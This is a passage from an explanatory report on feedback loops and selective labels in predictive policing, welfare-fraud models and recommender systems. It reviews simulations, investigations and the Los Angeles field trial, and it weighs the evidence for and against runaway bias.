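Lum and Isaac added feedback in a separate run. Whenever the algorithm flagged a square, they increased the number of crimes observed there by 20% and included the extra crimes in later forecasts. With feedback, the ratio of predicted crime in flagged squares to predicted crime elsewhere rose over time.

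The 20% is an assumption, and it limits how strong the loop can become. If a forecast gives past records fixed weights, the extra crimes raise each square's predicted rate by between 0% and 20%, so the ratio can rise by at most 20%. PredPol's algorithm could exceed this limit because it also re-estimates *θ*, and extra crimes recorded alongside real ones look like aftershocks. But real records still come from the whole city, wherever the simulated patrols go, and this limits the loop. The urn without reported crime has no comparable limit.

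Isaac's doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), describes the rule differently, as a 20% chance each day that police discover additional crime in a flagged square. If each discovery were one crime, a square flagged every day for a year would gain about 73 recorded crimes, even if it had no others. That would be a much stronger loop, because patrol discoveries alone could keep a square on the list.

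Critics also questioned the estimates of drug use because people do not always take drugs where they live. Lum and Isaac respond in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. They cite research suggesting that most drug use happens indoors, often at home, and note that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. They add that the feedback result does not depend on the estimates of where drug users live.

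### Two areas, simulated 300 times

Ensign and colleagues used the same Oakland data and PredPol implementation but made the feedback much stronger. In their main version, an area produced new records only on days when the officer visited it.

1. Each day, the algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a crime rate for each of two areas.
2. The officer's destination was drawn at random, with each area's chance equal to its share of the total predicted rate.
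3. The officer discovered crime at the rate implied by estimated drug use in that area, and those incidents went into the records.

The simulation covered one year and was repeated 300 times. It compared the area with the most recorded incidents first with the area that had the second most, and then with an area chosen at random. If patrols were proportional to crime, the busiest area would get 56.7% of them in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. The starting records could be misleading. The random area had 7 past incidents and the busiest area had 609, so the random area had about 1% of the pair's records but an estimated 39% of their drug crime.

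The share of patrols varied widely between runs and did not converge to the correct value. In the same paper's urn simulation, by contrast, patrols tended towards 100% in the busiest area. The short training window probably explains part of the difference. It covers only 180 visits, so even if both areas are equally likely to get each visit, an area's share typically varies by nearly 4 percentage points by chance. The next forecasts then build on that variation. The algorithm also gives extra weight to the most recent crimes.

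Ensign and colleagues then applied the repair they had developed for the urn, filtering the records before the algorithm used them. The share of patrols remained noisy but now fluctuated around the correct value.

They also ran a version that included crimes reported by residents. Without the filter, PredPol still seemed prone to runaway feedback, even with many reported incidents. Filtering only the discovered incidents again brought the predictions close to the correct rates.

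As with the urn, the repair works here because the simulated officers discover crime at its true rate and keep visiting both areas. Ensign and colleagues warn that the repair might not work if discovery or reporting is skewed.

### The developers' reply about reported crime

PredPol's developers objected that these simulations used the wrong kind of data. The company has said that it does not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) argue in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that most place-based algorithms rely on crimes reported mainly by the public, such as burglary, robbery and assault. They accept that reported crime could produce a feedback loop, but say the loop would direct patrols towards places where residents call for help. Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and Mohler was lead author of papers describing its algorithm.

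This is a good answer to the feedback simulations for burglary and similar crimes. If patrols do not affect how many burglaries residents report, the choice of streets does not select the labels, and there is no loop. The answer is weaker for other uses of the software. Isaac cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which PredPol's lobbyist told San Francisco police that the company could predict drug crime. A sales pitch doesn't prove that any police force used the software that way, but it makes the Oakland example less far-fetched. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that police have wide discretion over.

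Lum and Isaac respond that the reply holds only if crime reports are representative of all crime. That is a fair point about bias, but it does not show that a feedback loop exists, because uneven reporting biases the records even without one.

Patrols may have some effect on recorded crime, however. Isaac cites Levitt's 1998 study of 26 American cities, in which a 10% increase in police officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household larceny. Officers also discover some burglaries themselves, for instance by noticing a forced door. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018), Brantingham suggests that public reports are a much more important source, but says precise figures are hard to find.

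### Biased reports without a feedback loop

Brantingham also simulated how much biased recording it would take to distort the algorithm. He generated 620 crimes from an aftershock model with known parameters. To represent officers recording some crimes as less serious offences, he deleted between 2% and 20% of the crimes at random and re-estimated the parameters. With one exception, the average estimates stayed within the normal variation between unbiased runs until deletions reached about 20%. When he added crimes instead, the effects became a concern above about 5%.

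These thresholds are reassuring only for a narrow kind of bias. Brantingham points out that the results might differ if the changes affected clusters of crimes, and he did not simulate feedback. He also compared the effect of bias with the noise in estimates from about 600 crimes. Noise tends to average out over a longer period, but a consistent bias does not. Deleting the same fraction of crimes everywhere would also leave the average ranking of places unchanged, whereas patrols go to the wrong places when some areas lose more records than others.

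In a 2014 survey of about 10,000 Bogotá residents, the share of crime victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) used these figures to test a model similar to PredPol's, without any arrest data.

The researchers generated six years of synthetic crime, matching the amount in each district to the survey. They then made a second dataset by removing the share that victims would not have reported. They trained one model on all crimes and another on reported crimes only. They divided the city into one-kilometre squares and, on each of 189 days, selected the 50 with the highest predicted rates. They repeated the procedure 50 times.

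The model trained on all crimes gave each district about the right number of hot spots. The model trained on reported crimes did not, as two districts illustrate:

| District | Residents who were victims in six months | Victims who reported the crime | Predicted hot spots as a share of true hot spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 20.4% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 126.1% |

Kennedy's reporting rate is 2.2 times Usaquén's, but its ratio of predicted to true hot spots is six times as high. The cut-off at 50 squares partly explains the larger gap, because a square that falls from 50th to 51st place loses all its patrols. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where the reporting rate is 15%, a square needed on average 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot.

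Akpinar and colleagues got similar results from a simple moving average of past crimes, so the aftershock formula was not responsible. Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the correct number. But this correction often picked the wrong squares within a district, because it scaled up every square equally even though more crimes had gone unreported in some than in others. The survey also recorded where victims lived, which may not be where the crimes happened, so real police forces would find this correction even harder to make.

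The bias did not simply follow wealth. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's richest districts, while Kennedy is poorer and mainly working class. Patrols had no effect on crime or reporting in the simulation, so the bias did not grow through feedback. A model retrained on such reports would keep roughly the same bias indefinitely. Akpinar and colleagues note that a fuller model should include deterrence, since police could move patrols away from a neighbourhood because the patrols had prevented crime there.

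### Older methods and randomly generated crime

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* compares PredPol's algorithm with traditional hot spots policing, which maps the density of past crimes, over 300 simulated days in Baltimore. Both methods developed bias through feedback. PredPol's bias was smaller on average and its predictions were more accurate, but its bias grew faster and might have overtaken that of the older method in a longer simulation.

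When trained on all crimes recorded in 2018 and 2019, both methods tended to assign more officers to white neighbourhoods. The direction of racial bias therefore depends on which records the algorithm starts with, and in other cities it will not necessarily match the Oakland simulation.

The Baltimore paper also describes a 2022 simulation by Chapman and colleagues, who ran PredPol on crimes scattered at random, so there were no real hot spots. Police went to the ten highest-ranked areas. Clear hot spots had formed after 48 days, but none appeared when Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback. They attributed the hot spots to the model's assumptions. The Baltimore researchers doubt this, because only ten areas would have had police even if the model had ranked every area equally. The shortage of patrols may have been enough to create the hot spots.

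### Clicks as selective labels

A recommender system chooses which films, songs or articles to show each user, and learns from what they click or rate. A click is a selective label, since users normally can't click on something they haven't been shown. If a user doesn't click on an item, they may have disliked it, missed it at the bottom of a list, or never been shown it. As in lending, the feedback can reveal bad recommendations, but not good items that the system failed to recommend.

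Suppose two songs are equally appealing. Users click on the top song 20% of the time and the second song 10% of the time. Song A starts with 6 clicks and song B with 4, and the system puts the song with more clicks first. After 1,000 users, A has about 206 clicks and B about 104. A's share has risen from 60% to 66% and will settle at two-thirds.

If the system shows only the leading song, B stays at 4 clicks forever and A's share approaches 100%. If it shows both but divides the clicks by the normal click rate for each position, the new data give the songs equal scores. A small change in design determines whether the same starting imbalance grows without limit, settles or disappears. To correct for position, the operator needs to know how it affects clicks, and could measure this by sometimes showing the songs in random order.

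#### More similar choices, but no better ones

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated a range of recommenders that learn from choices they have influenced. Each item has a true utility for each simulated user, meaning the benefit that user would get from it. According to *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a software tool for simulating recommenders, users at each step see a list of items chosen for high predicted utility, with some random items mixed in. They select one based on its position in the list and their imperfect knowledge of its utility. Comparing a recommender trained once with one retrained repeatedly isolates the effect of the feedback loop.

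The loop made users' behaviour more similar without a corresponding gain in utility. It also increased the recommender's influence on which items people consumed. People with similar tastes should often receive similar recommendations, so Chaney and colleagues used recommendations perfectly matched to each user's preferences as a benchmark. Users' behaviour became more alike than it would have been under those recommendations.

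This result depends on users being unsure what they will like and being influenced by an item's position. If they knew how much they would like every item and read the whole list, its order would matter much less. The size of the effect in a real service therefore depends partly on how much its users rely on the recommendations.

#### Recommendations that change tastes

The loop is different if recommendations change what people want. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang et al., 2019) models how a user's interests change in response to the items shown. It calls the system degenerate if those interests move to extremes. It compares how quickly this happens depending on how accurate the recommender is, how much it explores, and how fast the pool of available items grows.

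A perfectly accurate recommender often leads to rapid degeneration because it keeps reinforcing the user interests it has correctly identified. Missing labels can't be the cause, since its estimates of those interests are already correct. This is a performative loop in the sense of the first section, and more accurate data would not fix it.

Jiang and colleagues find that the best remedies are continuous random exploration and a pool of items that grows at least linearly. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a service shows one item at a time from a pool of 100, for 10,000 rounds. If it always shows the user's favourite, that item appears 10,000 times. If it chooses at random, the favourite appears about 100 times. If the pool also gains a new item every round, the favourite appears only about 5 times, so the user's interest in it has far fewer opportunities to grow.

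Random exploration therefore works here by limiting repeated exposure, while in a review policy it works by providing missing labels. Its drawback is that users will often see items that don't interest them. The result assumes that exposure changes interests as the model describes. Jiang and colleagues note that interests can't be observed directly, so checking for degeneration in a real service would require a good proxy for them.

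#### Correcting for past recommendations

An operator may be able to break a loop caused by selective labels without showing more random items. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes the loop as a chain of causes. The first recommendations make some items more likely to receive ratings. The system estimates users' preferences from those recommendations and ratings, then uses the estimates to choose the next recommendations. After many rounds, its estimates depend on all its earlier recommendations.

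They use this description to derive an adjustment to the learning step, and prove that the adjustment can break the loop. This approach is appealing because the system can learn from the ratings it already has, without showing users items chosen only to help it learn.

The adjustment still needs positivity. If users had no chance to rate an item, the operator would need either to do some exploration or to assume that users feel about the unseen item as they do about similar ones. Correcting for selection also would not solve the problem that Jiang and colleagues describe, in which recommendations change users' tastes and the ratings may accurately reflect the changed tastes.

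### When a patrol loop settles or runs away

For patrols, much depends on how strongly the records respond to police presence. The following calculation is not taken from any of these papers. Suppose a police force divides its patrols between two areas in proportion to recent records, and that a 1% increase in patrols raises an area's recorded crime by about *e*%. If the first area has *c* times as much crime as the second, then after each update

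new patrol ratio = *c* × (old patrol ratio)^*e*

If *e* is between −1 and 1, the ratio settles at *c*^(1/(1 − *e*)). If *e* is 1, every update multiplies the ratio by *c*, so all patrols eventually go to the area with more crime. The table shows the result when one area has twice as much crime as the other and should therefore get 66.7% of patrols.

| How records respond to patrols | *e* | Final share of patrols |
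|---|---|---|
| Patrols deter crime, so records fall slightly | −0.2 | 64.1% |
| Patrols have no effect on records | 0 | 66.7% |
| Reporting rises slightly with police numbers | 0.154 | 69.4% |
| Records respond half as strongly as patrols | 0.5 | 80.0% |
| Patrols discover all recorded crime | 1 | 100% |

The third row uses Levitt's figure, which compares whole cities and may not apply to neighbourhoods. If it does, a system that relies on residents' reports would have a mild feedback loop that soon settles. The loop would also amplify differences in reporting. For example, Kennedy's reporting rate is 2.2 times Usaquén's, and this difference would have a 2.5-fold effect on patrols.

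The Bogotá simulation corresponds to *e* = 0, so all its bias comes from the reports. When Ensign and colleagues leave out reported crime, their simulation corresponds to *e* = 1, and nothing pulls patrols back to the correct share. Their filter reduces *e* to 0 by removing the effect of patrols on the records used for training. Chapman and colleagues also reduced *e* to 0 when they switched off feedback, and the hot spots in their simulation disappeared.

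Lum and Isaac's feedback simulation fits the formula less neatly, because a square gets either the full 20% increase or none. As their original article describes it, the loop is closer to the mild end, since most of the records do not depend on the simulated patrols. A hard cut-off can make even a mild loop matter more for squares near the edge of the list, where a few extra records may determine whether a square gets any patrols.

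In all of these simulations, the researchers set how strongly crime records respond to patrols through their rules for discovering and reporting crime, rather than measuring it. For a real police force, the response probably differs between burglary and drug possession.

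## Records of deployed systems: do the loops appear outside models?

Before anyone could conclude that a system in real use has a feedback loop, its records would have to show three things.

1. The system's choices changed the data. For example, officers patrolled where the software sent them and recorded crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.
2. The changed data altered the next model, which then chose differently from a model trained without them.
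3. The results moved away from the truth, as judged by a measure that the system's choices did not affect, such as a survey or a random sample of cases.

Each condition rules out a more ordinary explanation. If officers ignored the forecasts, the forecasts can't have caused a lopsided crime map. If the operator never retrained the model, the model may stay wrong, but not because it learned from labels it helped select. Without an independent measure, a system that concentrates on fewer people or places might be becoming more accurate. None of the cases below is known to meet all three conditions, often because nobody kept or released the records needed to check.

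### PredPol's forecasts and the police

The Markup analysed more than 5.9 million forecasts that PredPol made for 38 American cities and counties between February 2018 and January 2021. The forecasts were available because the company had left them on a server without a password. In at least 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In all 11 departments that supplied detailed arrest data, those neighbourhoods also had more arrests per head.

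Many whiter and better-off areas went years without a single prediction, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). This resembles lock-in, although the software could still receive data from areas with no patrols, because residents there can call the police. A feedback loop would produce the overall pattern, but so would software that copied an existing pattern of policing without making it worse.

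To find out whether the forecasts changed police activity, The Markup collected more than 270,000 arrest records. Arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day. This comparison is sensible because it compares each place with itself on different days. But it has little power where PredPol made predictions almost every day, as it did around public housing in ten of the jurisdictions, and it would miss a gradual shift of patrols into a neighbourhood. Arrests are also only a rough guide to the model's inputs, which were crime reports.

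Records of officers' visits to the predicted locations would be more direct evidence, but nearly every department refused to release them. Many forces apparently made little use of the forecasts. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most predicted locations, though they sometimes stayed for over an hour. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they had never passed the predictions on to individual officers, but police in Decatur, Georgia, said the software helped them decide where to patrol.

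The data also bear on the developers' argument that their system relies on crimes reported by the public. PredPol made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences for Piscataway, New Jersey, so at least one force received forecasts for the type of crime in the Oakland simulation. The company told The Markup that it advises police against using the software for such offences, because officers have discretion over them, but that each force makes its own decision. It is not known whether Piscataway's officers followed the forecasts.

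PredPol produced new forecasts every day from updated crime reports, so any records that patrols had added could have influenced later forecasts. But nobody has shown how many records patrols added, or compared the forecasts with an independent measure of crime over time. The company's chief executive said that areas received more predictions because their residents reported more crime. Even if that is true, differences in reporting alone could bias the forecasts, as in the Bogotá simulation. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a federal report from 2019 in which 41% of victims of violent crime had gone to the police, and white victims were less likely to do so than Black or Hispanic victims. This difference could tilt the forecasts towards Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods.

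#### Plainfield, where police ignored the forecasts

The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, were the only force to release a long run of visit records. Between 25 February and 18 December 2018, PredPol made 23,760 predictions for the city, and officers were at the predicted place and time in only 129 cases. The Markup at first assumed the records were incomplete. Police officials then said that they had bought the software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols, and that the 129 visits were coincidences.

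Plainfield had no loop because the forecasts did not change where officers went. This also makes the city's data unusually good for measuring the forecasts' accuracy. When officers follow a forecast and no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the officers may have deterred the crime. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) avoided this problem by using the 23,631 predictions that no officer had visited. Fewer than 100 of them matched a later reported crime of the predicted type.

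That success rate, below half a percent, makes the software look worse than it was. Plainfield had 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults in the period, and PredPol made 5,722 unvisited predictions of them. Even if every incident had matched a different prediction, the success rate would have been only 2.4%. A fairer test compares the share of crime that fell inside the predicted boxes with the share of the city that the boxes covered. The last column below is a rough calculation that does not come from The Markup. It assumes a city of six square miles, 12-hour shifts and the 600-foot boxes that The Markup used for matching.

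| Crime | Reported incidents | Incidents inside a matching box | Share of incidents | Share of city covered at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 139 | 20 | 14% | about 2% |
| Burglary | 116 | 8 | 7% | about 4% |

The forecasts for robbery and assault were clearly better than boxes placed at random, but those for burglary were not much better. Random boxes are a low standard because crime clusters in a few places that local officers already know. The Markup quotes a police chief from Elgin, Illinois, who wrote that many officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's.

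There were too few coincidental visits to detect either deterrence or extra recording. Officers were present for 44 predictions of robbery or assault and 37 of burglary, and nobody reported a matching crime in any of those 81 cases. At the success rates for unvisited boxes, the expected number was only about 0.3.

#### What happened to PredPol

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, the month when The Markup's data for the city end. When The Markup contacted the forces in its dataset, 13 replied, and 11 said they no longer used the software. PredPol had by then renamed itself Geolitica. The Markup, citing Wired, reported that the company planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to a similar product of its own.

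SoundThinking said it had not bought the source code for the prediction model of Geolitica, formerly PredPol. Former PredPol customers who still buy forecasts in 2026 are therefore unlikely to be using the model simulated by Lum and Isaac and by Ensign and colleagues. Any claim about feedback in SoundThinking's newer product would need evidence from that product's own records.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

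Rotterdam's system comes closer to a demonstrated loop, because the city acted on its model's scores and retrained the model every year. Between 2017 and 2021 the city used the model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of having broken the benefit rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Hundreds of people lost their benefits, according to *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an investigation by the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch broadcaster VPRO.

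Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and, because of a mistake by the city, most of its training data, which described people the city had already investigated. Rotterdam confirmed that the data combined people selected by the model, people chosen at random and people from "theme" studies of particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Some investigations began with anonymous tips. The model's choices therefore affected the data that the city used for retraining, so the first of the three conditions holds. It is unclear how much those choices altered the next model, because nobody has published a comparison with a model trained without the cases they added.

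The training data were unrepresentative. About half of the people in them had a recorded breach of the rules, deliberate or not, compared with about 21% in the city's random sample. But the model's own selections probably do not explain most of this difference. Internal documents describe the model as only 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means breaches were 1.5 times as common among its selections as in the random sample, the rate among them was about 32%. Combining these selections with randomly chosen people could not produce a rate of 50%. The rest of the difference would have to come from tips and theme studies, or from a decision to balance the training data.

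The training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of the same size would have contained about 880. A simple runaway loop would have filled the data with young people, because age was the most important factor in the risk score and younger people scored higher.

Even a random sample of 1,000 recipients would have included about 69 people under 27, more than the whole dataset contained. Earlier versions of the model may rarely have selected young people, few of the model's selections may have reached the training data, or some other rule may have kept young people out of these investigations. In any of these cases, the model's high risk scores for young people rested on very few examples. This serious fault could have become self-reinforcing once the city began investigating more young people, but the data do not show that it did.

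Rotterdam could have used its random sample to see, year by year, which breaches the model was missing. But the city withheld the labels, and Lighthouse Reports could not tell which people in the data came from the random sample. Rotterdam also changed the model's variables four times before it suspended the system in 2021, so a comparison of successive versions would mix the effects of feedback with those of redesign. Lighthouse Reports describes a "positive feedback loop" as a general danger of biased training data and does not claim to have measured one in Rotterdam.

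The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, also examined the system. Its 2021 report, *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured Technology"), found that the model might produce biased results, for instance by using low literacy as a proxy for other characteristics, and that the city had taken too few precautions. It also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than older methods. Without such a comparison, a city is unlikely to notice if a model gets worse with each update. The office's second report, *Kleur Bekennen*, was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*. Both reports covered the city's use of algorithms in general, and their finding of possible bias does not show whether the model had a feedback loop.

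#### A bias that reversed without feedback

Amsterdam's experience shows why a change in a model's errors is weak evidence of a loop. The city built a model to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes its performance. As in Rotterdam, the training data came from past investigations. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients.

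The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and had experts recheck the ones it flagged. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality. The city then reweighted the original training data, and most of this gap disappeared. But when the city used the corrected model on all new applications between June and August 2023, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city shelved the project that November.

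The correction had only reweighted old cases, so the model had not learned from any of its own selections, though someone who saw only the results could have mistaken this reversal for a feedback loop. Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal hard to explain, but thinks the large number of wrong flags likely arose because the city set the threshold too low. That is an easy mistake when breaches are far more common in the training data than among real applicants.

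In the earlier trial, the city could compare the model's mistakes with those of its caseworkers, which followed a different pattern. During the pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening completely, so the city no longer knew how they would have judged the same applications.

### What people watch and listen to

Recommender systems leave much longer records than police forces or welfare offices. MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, has many years of user ratings. Nguyen and colleagues (2014) used them to check whether people's choices narrowed over time and whether the recommendations caused this.

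The researchers discarded each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had chosen those films to learn the user's tastes, and all ratings from the next three months. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used descriptive tags from users to measure how similar the films in each block were. One group of users had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and another had never taken any.

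Film choices narrowed both for people who took recommendations and for people who ignored them, but they narrowed less for those who took them. If recommendations were the main cause, choices should have narrowed less for the people who ignored them. Nguyen suggests that some narrowing is natural as people develop preferences. However, the users chose their own groups. People who like trying unfamiliar films may also be more willing to follow recommendations, and they might have watched a variety of films on any site.

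*Exploring the filter bubble* (2014) also reports in its abstract that people who took recommendations gave the films higher ratings, though nobody could rate the films they never saw. Variety is also an imperfect proxy for users' true preferences. A user may watch fewer kinds of film because the site keeps them from finding others they would like, or because its recommendations match their tastes.

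#### Newer records disagree

Studies of other services have reached different conclusions. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes research on Spotify that found that the music people found for themselves was more varied than the music algorithms chose for them. In a study of clicks, users who followed recommendations increasingly formed clusters with similar behaviour. But research on books found that recommendations increased variety across the whole market because they helped less popular books more than popular ones. These results can all be true, since one person's choices can narrow while the market as a whole becomes more varied.

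*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) followed users of a video app for seven days. It compared the proportion of available categories each person had interacted with to the median user's. By this measure, narrowness stayed roughly stable among people who watched at least three videos a day and rose among those who watched fewer. This is some evidence against a loop that works through clicks, which should be strongest among active users because they supply the most data. But people who watch very little will cover few categories whatever the app shows them, and a week is short for a process that may take months.

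Real users' tastes can change during a study, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the recommendations. *PersonaAct* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using software agents that imitate users with fixed interests. The agents used the Chinese video site Bilibili with new accounts. After 800 interactions, the variety of recommended videos had fallen by 20% for one simulated user and 40% for another.

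This is fairly direct evidence that what an account watches affects what the site shows it next, but weaker evidence of harm. A site that has no data on a new user has reason to start with a broad mix, so some narrowing would occur even if its estimate of the user's interests became perfect. To identify a harmful loop, the researchers would need to know which videos the simulated user would have liked but was no longer shown.

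*Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (2024) compared listening data from the streaming service Deezer with LFM-2b, a public dataset that researchers often use. On Deezer, some people listened only to music from their own country, some to none of it, and many listened to a mix. In LFM-2b, few people listened mostly to local music. A study of whether recommendations reduce local listening could start from very different listening habits depending on which dataset it used.

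Measuring at a single date can also mislead researchers. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) argues for combining measurements at the end of a study with measurements over time. If two services end a year with the same variety, only measurements over time would show that one had been losing variety every month while the other had been stable.

### Why better records may still not be enough

In all these cases, measuring the bias requires outcomes that the system did not collect. Suppose a welfare office investigates 1,000 of its 30,000 recipients and finds 300 breaches. A year later, with a retrained model, it investigates another 1,000 and finds 350. If the model has stopped selecting a group in which breaches are becoming more common, the rate among the other 29,000 people might have risen from 20% to 25%. The office would then be finding 50 more breaches and missing 1,450 more, but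 it would naturally conclude from its own results that the model had improved.

The Plainfield study shows another problem with police records. The Markup could judge the accuracy of the forecasts only where officers had not acted on them, and there the forecasts could not have started a loop. Where officers do act on forecasts, a loop is possible, but their patrols may both deter crime and uncover it, so the records no longer show what would have happened without the patrols.

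Fuller disclosure would help with the first two conditions. Records of each forecast and each visit would show whether officers followed the software, and archived versions of the model would let researchers retrain it without the data its own forecasts had produced. The third condition would still require repeated random checks.

Even a random sample can miss a loop that affects a small group. If a city the size of Rotterdam checked 500 recipients at random each year, it would know the overall rate of breaches to within about 4 percentage points. But only about 35 of them would be under 27. With a true rate near 21%, the rate measured in that group would have to change by about 19 points from one year to the next before the city could rule out chance with 95% confidence. Pooling several years would mix the model versions the city wants to compare.

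## Field experiments and random audits in policing, tax and recommendation

The IRS selects about 14,000 tax returns a year at random for audit, including ones that look honest, and so collects labels that a risk-based policy would have missed. In a Los Angeles trial, police officers received a patrol map drawn by either an algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random each day. The trial doesn't supply such labels, but it provides a rare measurement of how patrols affect crime records.

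### The Los Angeles trial

Three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department tested the algorithm behind PredPol between November 2011 and January 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure.

1. Each day the algorithm and an analyst separately marked 20 squares per shift, 150 metres on a side, where they expected burglaries, car thefts or thefts from cars.
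2. Once both maps were final, a random draw decided which one the officers received.
3. Officers visited the squares when they had time to spare. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that some came from an algorithm.

Officers used the algorithm's map on 249 days and the analyst's on 261. The best-known result, a 7.4% reduction in crime from patrols guided by the algorithm, comes from a regression of each day's crime on the minutes officers spent in the marked squares. On algorithm days, each additional 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. The slope for analyst days was about half as steep, equivalent to a 3.5% reduction, and could be due to chance.

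Chance could also explain the difference between the slopes, which is smaller than its standard error. Brantingham and colleagues concede that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime by more. The patrol minutes were also not randomised. Officers have less spare time on days with many calls, so the slope could be downward even if patrols deterred no crime.

The random draw makes it fair to compare all crime on algorithm days with all crime on analyst days. Foothill division had 346 target crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. Southwest had 981 on its 117 algorithm days and 986 on its 117 analyst days. These counts are too small to reliably reveal a 4% difference, so they don't prove the maps equally good, but they give no sign that the choice of map mattered much.

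Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three of their co-authors sat on its advisory board. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* notes this interest. It contrasts their result with that of the research organisation RAND, whose randomised evaluation of a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

#### Whether patrols created records

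Researchers who simulated patrols had to assume how strongly crime records respond to police presence. The Los Angeles trial provides a measurement for property crime, because the algorithm marked its squares every day but officers received them only on some days. In Southwest, the algorithm's squares contained 46 of the target crimes reported on days when officers had the analyst's map, and 38 on days when they had the algorithm's. If patrols had generated many extra burglary and theft reports, the count should have been higher on the days officers had the algorithm's map.

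The drop from 46 to 38 may be due to deterrence or chance. By a rough calculation, counts this small are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly a half to a rise of about a quarter. That range includes the 20% increase that Lum and Isaac assumed in their Oakland simulation, although their simulation concerned drug crime.

Patrols did return to the same streets. In Southwest, 97% of the algorithm's squares reappeared on the next day's map and 62% were still there after thirty days, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. This persistence alone is not evidence of a loop, because the algorithm's background rate uses a year of data and its map would be stable even if patrols had no effect on the records. The algorithm also predicted about twice as many crimes as the analyst.

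#### Arrests by ethnicity

Brantingham and colleagues reanalyzed the trial to see whether the algorithm had changed who was arrested. Across the three divisions, the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Total arrests also did not rise on algorithm days.

Inside the marked squares, however, officers made about 326 arrests in the algorithm's squares and 169 in the analyst's, after adjusting for North Hollywood's unequal number of days. In Southwest, they made 158 arrests of Black people in the algorithm's squares and 71 in the analyst's. Black people accounted for 76% of arrests in the algorithm's squares and 70% in the analyst's, a difference small enough to be chance. A group's share of arrests can therefore stay the same while the number of arrests of that group doubles in the places the algorithm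 picks. This barely affects division-wide totals, because even in Southwest the algorithm's squares accounted for only 8% of arrests.

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the extra crime in the algorithm's squares. Arrests per recorded crime were the same for both kinds of map in two divisions and lower for the algorithm's maps in the third. Dividing arrests by recorded crime is a reasonable adjustment if the crime records are independent of patrols. But the count covers all types of crime, including offences that officers may discover themselves. If patrols added both arrests and recorded crimes, the ratio would hide the increase in arrests.

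#### Why the trial cannot test for drift

Equal arrest patterns would not rule out runaway feedback in the algorithm. The trial randomised whether officers used the algorithm's map or the analyst's each day, but crime reports from both kinds of day went into the same records. Every night the software refitted its model to the previous 365 days of reports, whichever map officers had used. A report added by an algorithm-guided patrol on Monday could therefore influence the algorithm's map on Tuesday, and the analyst could see it too, so any drift in the records would affect both arms of the trial.

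The trial was also short compared with the model's training window. On the last day in Foothill, more than half of the days in that window predated the trial. The model was also not trained on arrests, so arrests could have changed without any drift in the forecasts, or vice versa.

The choice of control group also limits the comparison. The Los Angeles analysts worked mainly from maps of the past week's crimes. If earlier patrols had distorted those maps, the distortion would have affected both the analysts and the algorithm, and it would cancel out when the two were compared. Brantingham and colleagues accept that their data can't show whether arrests were biased under both conditions.

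A trial to test for drift would need two groups of districts, each with its own model and records. One model would train on everything its patrols find, the other would train without patrol findings, and both would go through many updates. The trial would also need an independent measure of crime, such as a survey of victims.

### Random tax audits in the United States

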